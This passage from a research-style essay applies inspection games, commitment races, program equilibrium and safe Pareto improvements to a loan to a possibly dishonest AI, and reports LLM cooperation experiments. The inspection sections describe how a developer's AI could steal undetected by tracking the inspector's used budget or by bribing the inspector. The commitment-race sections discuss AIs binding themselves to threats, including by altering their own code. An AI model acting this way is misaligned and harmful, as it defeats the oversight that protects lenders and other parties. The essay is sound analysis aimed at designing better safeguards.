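*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) considers games in which an inspector wants to check only if the other side is cheating, and the other side wants to cheat only if nobody is checking. If they act at the same time, both have to randomise. If the inspector first commits publicly to the same probability of inspecting, the other side obeys the rules every time. The inspector does better than without the commitment, and the other side does exactly as well.

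The loan fits this pattern. If a lender with a threshold of 100% commits to inspecting just over 80% of the time, she averages $18,400 instead of $17,600, and the developer still gets $20,000.

A limited budget for inspections complicates this. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the other side plans at most one violation. It gains 1 if the violation goes unnoticed and loses 1 if the inspector catches it, and getting caught ends the game. The inspector should commit to a one-in-three chance of inspecting in the first period. The other side then obeys in the first period but cheats in the second if the inspection has already been used. A developer that can count a lender's inspections would also know when it could steal without being caught.

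The inspector also has to prove she is keeping to the announced probability. The paper gives the hypothetical example of using a roulette wheel to decide whether to inspect. A lender could hold a public draw from 00 to 99 after the developer has sent its AI, and inspect whenever the number is 80 or below. That gives an 81% chance of inspection, and the developer can check each time whether she followed the draw.

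### Getting the inspection done properly

Even after a lender has paid a programmer in advance for an inspection, she may be tempted to skip it, because the two can renegotiate. Suppose he charges $2,000 for work that costs him $1,500 in time and effort. If he skips the work and quietly returns $1,000, he makes $1,000 instead of $500, and she saves $1,000. The developer, who has seen only the receipt, doesn't know about the refund. The lender would do better to have the programmer send the developer a signed report before she lends.

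A signed report doesn't show how carefully the inspector did the work. A subsidy for inspections has this weakness too. Suppose a regulator pays lenders $2,500 for each inspection but can't tell a thorough one from a glance that costs $200 and reveals nothing. If all lenders inspected thoroughly, developers would send only honest AIs. A lender could then save $1,800 by glancing instead, without any risk. Some lenders would do so, and developers would start to cheat again. Lenders would be indifferent between the two kinds of inspection when 1.8% of AIs were dishonest, which is little better than the 2% in the good equilibrium without a subsidy.

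The subsidy wouldn't remove the bad equilibrium either. A lender who expects every AI to be dishonest can glance at the AI, collect $2,300 and refuse the loan. Since a glance reveals nothing, no developer would gain by sending her an honest AI. A subsidy removes the bad equilibrium only if lenders must actually inspect the AI to be paid.

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) proposes a contract that gives a monitor a reason to do the job even if its observations are private and costly, and works out exactly when such a contract is possible. For the loan, a regulator could try planting dishonest AIs among the genuine ones and paying inspectors a bonus for each one they report. If 5% of AIs were plants, a bonus of $36,000 would offset the $1,800 that an inspector could save by glancing. But a dishonest developer could still bribe the inspector, who could infer from the bribe that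 the AI wasn't a plant and that passing it would forfeit no bonus.

A lender with many loans could put a manager in charge of inspections. In *Delegation as Commitment*, Mookherjee considers a government that audits tax returns but can make credible promises only about the overall figures, because outsiders can't check how it divides the audit budget. The government can do as well as one able to commit to every detail if it hands audit policy to a manager whose pay depends on those figures, but not if it keeps control and makes promises about the figures itself. A lender could similarly tie a manager's pay to published totals, such as the number of inspections and the losses from theft, but developers would have to trust the lender not to change the manager's contract in private.

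Kovařík suggested in 2025 that a regulator could also require inspections and fine people who skip them. This might cost less than penalties large enough to deter theft, because skipping an inspection saves much less than a theft earns. The regulator would still have to tell careful inspections from careless ones.

### Experiments with language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these arrangements in experiments with AI agents. The agents played four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate, but individuals are tempted not to: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers keep undercutting each other's prices. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own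 points, tried every combination of models, and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

They added four kinds of mechanism to the games:

- **Repetition:** the same agents play together again and can remember the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** agents change partners each round and see a new partner's record. In one version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** agents can let a mediator act for them, and everyone knows its plan in advance. For example, it might cooperate if all of them delegate to it and defect otherwise.
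- **Contracts:** agents agree on payments to one another that depend on what each one does.

The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. In the table, 0% means that the average payoff was what the agents would get if they all defected, and 100% means it was what they would get if they all cooperated. The last column shows results from a simulated population in which the more successful models gradually displaced the others.

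| Mechanism | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not measured |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | Not measured |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Reputation did worst of the four, although a lender who dealt with a different developer each time would rely on it. Extra information about earlier partners made it less effective. The agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they didn't reward partners who had just cooperated, and cooperated with them less than with partners who had no record.

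Contracts, which resemble a forfeited deposit, and mediation, which resembles a program that makes the decision, did better. But the experiment enforced both automatically. Agents couldn't cancel a contract they had accepted, and nobody could bribe the mediator. The results therefore show that language models can often design and use binding arrangements, but not that those arrangements would survive renegotiation. The models also found contracts harder to write for the trust game, the closest of the four to the loan. For most models, only 50% to 67% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation stable in that game, compared with 83% for Claude.

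Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation and contracts can each support, in a subgame perfect equilibrium, any outcome that all players prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can too, if another round is likely enough. But in their four games, everyone defecting remains a subgame perfect equilibrium under every mechanism, just as refusal does in the loan.

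The experiments didn't include inspection, which Tewolde and colleagues list as a possible extension. They also left out commitments by one player alone, because such a commitment can't produce cooperation in their games. So the experiments didn't test whether a language model would turn down a 99% AI after paying to inspect it, or whether a developer's model would expect that refusal.

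## When both sides make commitments

A counterparty's threat to walk away can still ruin a deal that both sides want, even if the developer believes the threat, because the developer may have made a conflicting one. Suppose the counterparty promises to refuse any AI that cooperates less than 100% of the time, and the developer promises never to send one that cooperates more than 86% of the time. The loan can't go ahead if both keep their promises.

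The developer and the counterparty want different acceptance thresholds because the threshold also determines how they share the gain. When an inspection costs $2,000, the counterparty does best with a threshold of 100%. The developer would prefer one just above 85%, which would give the developer almost $32,000 on average and the counterparty almost nothing.

Suppose that, before they meet, each side either binds itself to its own figure or stays flexible. If only one side binds itself, the other goes along with that figure. If neither does, they settle on 93%. The formulas for the good equilibrium at each threshold give these average payoffs, in thousands of dollars, with the counterparty's first:

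| | Developer stays flexible | Developer binds itself to 86% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterparty binds herself to 100% | 17.6, 20 | 0, 0 |
| Counterparty stays flexible | 9.4, 25.6 | 1.1, 31.2 |

This is a game of Chicken. Whoever binds itself first gets its own figure, provided the other side finds out in time. If neither knows what the other has done, each has to guess. The counterparty does better to bind herself unless she thinks the developer is more than 88% likely to do the same, because she gets so little by giving way. The developer does better to bind itself only if it thinks she is less than 22% likely to. If she puts the developer's chance at 50% and it puts hers at 10%, both bind themselves and the deal fails. (Promises that rarely bind, like those in Tatur's model, would do less harm, since a side that found itself free could still compromise.)

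### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (2019), by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that advanced AIs might commit themselves too early and end up in disastrous clashes of this kind. The argument has five steps:

1. Some agents choose actions only for their expected consequences. They don't care how their options came about, even if someone arranged them to apply pressure.
2. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats itself, unless this would damage its reputation too much.
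3. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.
4. Each agent then has a reason to commit early, although both would make better commitments if they first learned more.
5. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may make incompatible commitments that they can't undo.

"First" refers to what each agent knows when it decides, not to clock time. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses a different formula for a fair division. When they meet many years later, their resolutions lock them into a war.

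Kokotajlo concedes that reputation usually prevents this among people. Even a purely calculating child won't hand over lunch money if that will attract more bullies. He thinks AIs may be more exposed than people, because they can make drastic commitments by altering their code and some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. But he was not certain that the problem is big.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar clash in 1984. Two people share a desert island, and one of them has a bomb and always carries out his threats, which lets him enslave the other. The victim escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats, and making sure the owner of the bomb knows this. One day the owner forgets and threatens to set off the bomb unless the victim gives him a coconut. The victim ignores the threat, so the owner sets off the bomb and kills them both.

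Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races trap only agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. Suppose he and another player are dividing $10, and he considers an even split fair. If the other player demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns the other player slightly less than $5 on average, no matter how early it is made. He proposed the same kind of probabilistic refusal for unfair offers. In the threshold dispute, a counterparty who inspected every AI could accept the 86% AI up to 64% of the time. The developer would then average no more than $20,000, which it could also get by sending an honest AI.

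Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably cope, but he wasn't confident that people would build such agents. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, raises a more basic doubt in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). DiGiovanni argues that a policy of fair demands and proportionate refusals prevents clashes only if nearly everyone adopts it or the others adapt to it.

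DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect either. Two agents that accept the same theory of rational choice may still model a situation differently or notice different evidence. An agent that follows the fair policy also refuses to adapt to other agents' demands, to avoid being exploited, and other agents may refuse to adapt for the same reason. A developer that expected most lenders to give in might bind itself to 86% without finding out how a particular lender would respond. That lender's refusals would then deny the developer any extra profit, but more than a third of the loans would fail. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he objects to treating this as guaranteed.

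*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes the fourth step, in particular the idea that agents have too little time to think. It argues that an agent only has to decide before it reads the other players' commitments and before its own reasoning grows too long for them to simulate, and that neither deadline is urgent. This answers the worry about haste well, but a developer could think for a year and still bind itself to 86% before looking at the lender's threshold. DiGiovanni regards this as the more fundamental problem. Agents may clash because each deliberately avoids learning what the other demands, even if neither has overlooked anything.

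### Promises that depend on each other

A player might avoid the race by making its promise conditional on the other side's. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied an extreme version of this in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing an action.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, and neither player gains by switching because any other program would face defection. In the loan game, both sides could submit a program that makes the loan and repays it if the two texts match, and otherwise refuses to lend. The developer would get $20,000 by submitting the matching text and nothing otherwise. A stray space in either text would stop the loan, but researchers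 have also designed programs that try to prove that the other program will cooperate.

The same method supports many other deals. If the matching text has the AI repay only 90% of the time, the counterparty averages $8,000 and the developer $28,000, and again neither gains by submitting a different program. Any repayment rate from 5/6 to 100% works too, and so do two programs that always refuse. Results of this type, known as folk theorems, typically show that any achievable payoffs can occur in equilibrium if each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. The drawback, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, is that the players may still have to agree on one of these outcomes. If the counterparty submits a program for 100% and the developer submits one for 86%, the texts don't match and there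 is no loan.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how two programs can clash even if each reads the other perfectly. Suppose two people send AI programs to arrange a meeting in one of three time slots. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the programs choose different slots, both people get nothing. Suppose also that each person expects the other's program to insist on that person's favourite slot unless it meets a program that never gives way. Each person then does best to submit a program that never gives way, so they don't meet.

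Tennenholtz's model assumes that the players submit complete programs at the same time, and a Nash equilibrium requires each program to be a best response to the other. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, also by DiGiovanni, drops both assumptions. Two AIs can prepare before they bargain. They can commit in stages, for example by ruling out some programs first and choosing among the rest later. They can also open or close the channels through which they learn about each other's commitments. Their abilities may change over time, and they need not be able to read each other's source code. Bargaining begins once each AI knows which program the other has settled on.

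For simplicity, the model still assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that neither AI has private information, and that only two AIs interact at a time, so reputation plays no explicit part. Even so, the AIs may lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% of a resource for one and 70% for the other. Each then does whatever it planned to do if the talks failed, such as leaving the resource alone or fighting over it.

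One side can avoid a clash by waiting and adjusting to the other's commitment, but the other side can take advantage of this. In the loan example, the counterparty could promise to insist on 100% unless the developer had already bound itself to a lower figure, and to accept that figure if it was profitable. Her promise would never clash with the developer's, but a developer that knew about it would bind itself to 86%, and she would average $1,100. DiGiovanni argued in 2023 that an agent that waits to learn the other side's demand loses the chance to influence it. Some agents will therefore prefer to risk a clash.

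### Making a clash less costly

If the two sides can't rule out clashes, they may be able to change what happens when they clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed this in 2022 and called such changes safe Pareto improvements. A safe Pareto improvement leaves no player worse off, whatever the players would otherwise have done, and in some cases leaves at least one better off. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory. They could instead tell their delegates to hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

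A softer fallback can also change how hard people bargain. Suppose the lender and the developer agree that if their promises clash, they will make a smaller loan that earns them $2,000 each. The lender would always bind herself to 100%, because she would get $2,000 from a clash but only $1,100 by giving way. The developer would have to back down every time, so if it had hoped to win the dispute, it would reject the fallback.

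DiGiovanni makes a similar objection to another of Yudkowsky's suggestions, in which each side starts with the division it considers fair. If they disagree, each makes a series of further offers, every one worse for both sides and less favourable to itself, until their offers meet. But an AI that expects its opponent to back down may refuse to take part, because an opponent that no longer feared a costly conflict might demand more. The opponent could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded otherwise.

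DiGiovanni and colleagues look for a fallback that players would accept. In their scheme, each player submits a default program and instructions for renegotiating. If the defaults would lead to an inefficient result, the programs compare the sets of outcomes that each would accept instead and choose an outcome that is in both. Each player maximises its expected payoff given its own beliefs about the other's program, and these beliefs may be wrong.

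They prove (Theorem 3) that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, players have no reason to avoid programs that together guarantee each of them a minimum payoff. This minimum is the player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In the scheduling example the minimum is 1 each, so two assistants that both insisted on their favourite slot would fall back on the third slot. Accepting this fallback doesn't weaken a player's position, because the player never concedes more than the other side's minimum.

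The theorem requires each player to be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Each must also be certain that adding the fallback to its set won't lead the other player to withdraw outcomes that the first player would have preferred. The programs must also be able to read each other's code precisely.

In the threshold dispute, the minimum would be $1,100 for the counterparty and $20,000 for the developer, which is what each gets by giving way to the other. At least for the developer, this is much better than no loan. But if both sides count on the fallback, neither loses anything by binding itself to its own threshold, and they could end up with a total of $21,100 instead of the $37,600 they would share at a threshold of 100%. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that their method can't guarantee more than this minimum in general.

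### Improving every outcome in proportion

Sauerberg and Oesterheld take a different approach, which leaves the incentives unchanged. In the token games they introduced in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, players first commit to what they will do after each possible combination of announcements, and then make their announcements. These commitments are ex post verifiable because others can see both the announcements and what follows. The commitments are chosen so that each player's new payoff is a fixed multiple of the old one plus a constant. The players then face the same strategic problem as before, so they should play it the same way, and they don't need to agree on what that way is.

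In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld add the possibility of payments between the players. Applied to the threshold dispute, their method gives these payoffs, in thousands of dollars with the counterparty's first:

| Who binds itself | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the counterparty | 17.6, 20 | 17.6, 20 |
| Neither | 9.4, 25.6 | 12, 25.6 |
| Only the developer | 1.1, 31.2 | 6.4, 31.2 |
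| Both | 0, 0 | 5.6, 0 |

If neither side binds itself, or only the developer does, they now use a threshold of 100% and the counterparty pays the developer $5,600 or $11,200. This payment wastes less than a lower threshold, which would compensate the developer by letting its AI steal. If both bind themselves, a lottery gives the loan a 15% chance of going ahead, and the developer pays the counterparty $20,000 if the loan goes ahead. The counterparty's new payoff is always about 5.6 plus 0.68 times her old one, so she still does better to bind herself unless she thinks the developer is more than 88% likely to bind itself.

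The developer gains nothing from this agreement. The counterparty can't reward the developer for signing, because the reward would leave her worse off in the case where only she commits, and the agreement would no longer be safe.

Such one-sided improvements are common. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games, with three to nine actions per player, and checked how often a safe Pareto improvement existed.

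| What the players can commit to | Share of games with a safe Pareto improvement |
| --- | --- |
| A single outcome | 7.5% |
| A single outcome, with payments | 10.1% |
| A token game | 9.0% |
| A token game in which players can destroy some of their own payoff | 10.6% |
| A token game with payments | 46.3% |

Payments make token games useful in far more cases, but in 71% of the games where payments made an improvement possible, only one player could gain. Where both could gain, payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use. The payoffs were also random, so these results are weak evidence of how often real disputes would allow an improvement.

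Both players can gain in many more games if they can sell a kind of bet to an outsider. Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which the players' payoffs add up to −18 if they crash and 6 otherwise. The players commit to replace any crash with a better outcome and to pay the gain of 24 to whoever holds the bet. After paying, they are as badly off as if they had crashed, so their incentives don't change, but they keep what the outsider paid for the bet. If each player dares with probability 1/6, they would crash one time in 36, so the bet is worth 2/3. Selling it raises their combined average payoff from 5 1/3 to 6, the most possible in this game.

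This works only if the players sell the bet before making any other commitments, since they could otherwise raise its price by making a crash more likely. A lender and a developer would therefore have to sell the bet before either named a threshold.

### A delay before promises bind

Another proposal makes every promise provisional for a fixed period. Both sides post their promises on a shared system that records the time, such as a blockchain. Before the period ends, each side submits a sealed decision to keep its promise or withdraw it. Only the side that posted later may make its decision conditional on the other side's.

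Suppose the counterparty posts a threshold of 100% at 9:00, the developer posts a ceiling of 86% at 9:01, and each promise becomes binding after an hour. The developer can submit a decision to withdraw its ceiling if her threshold stands. The counterparty keeps her threshold because she knows it will bind while the developer can still back down. The loan goes ahead at 100%. Without the delay, the two promises would have clashed.

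If the developer had posted first, she would have backed down instead. Being a minute faster is therefore worth $16,500 to her and $11,200 to the developer, so both have a reason to post a figure before thinking about it. The proposal allows this race to post first but is designed to prevent later ones. For example, the delay has a fixed length so that the two sides don't race to end it. Neither side may submit its sealed decision too soon, since a quick decision would suggest that it didn't mean to withdraw.

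The delay also gives both sides time to improve on a hasty first promise. If the developer posted first, the counterparty could offer it $12,000 to withdraw its ceiling and accept a threshold of 100%. The counterparty would then average $5,600 instead of $1,100, and the developer $32,000 instead of $31,200. To make this safe for the developer, the proposal lets whichever side promised first make its withdrawal conditional on the other side's new promise, if both agree.

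The main weakness is that nobody has to use the system. A developer that could sign an ordinary contract with immediate effect would have no reason to wait an hour. The proposal works only if promises are easier to make or more credible on the system than elsewhere.

### Which remedies suit the two promises

In the basic loan, the developer's promise not to randomise would settle the dispute over thresholds without any of these remedies. An AI that doesn't randomise either always repays or never does, so the developer couldn't insist on one that repays 86% of the time. But a developer that hoped to win the dispute could earn up to $11,200 more per loan by not making the promise. The dispute also returns if the AI can keep some of the profit without randomising. For example, the developer might commit to an AI that keeps $39,000 of the $40,000, while the counterparty commits to refusing anything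 less than $20,000.

A delay would work well for the counterparty's threshold, because the system would only have to record two public numbers and neither side would need to read the other's code. Her threshold would have to become binding before the developer chose an AI. Otherwise, the developer could still hope that she would withdraw it.

Promises that depend on each other could work similarly if they covered only the threshold and the ceiling. Tennenholtz's programs also carry out the players' actions. A program that repaid the loan would have to bind the developer against the full $80,000 temptation to steal, and a developer that could bind itself that strongly wouldn't need a limited commitment.

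Agreements with payments fall in between. Under the agreement in the table above, the counterparty would sometimes have to pay $11,200 that she would rather keep, and the developer would sometimes have to pay $20,000. A developer that keeps its word only when breaking it would gain it at most $13,300 could keep a promise not to randomise, but nobody could rely on it to pay the $20,000.
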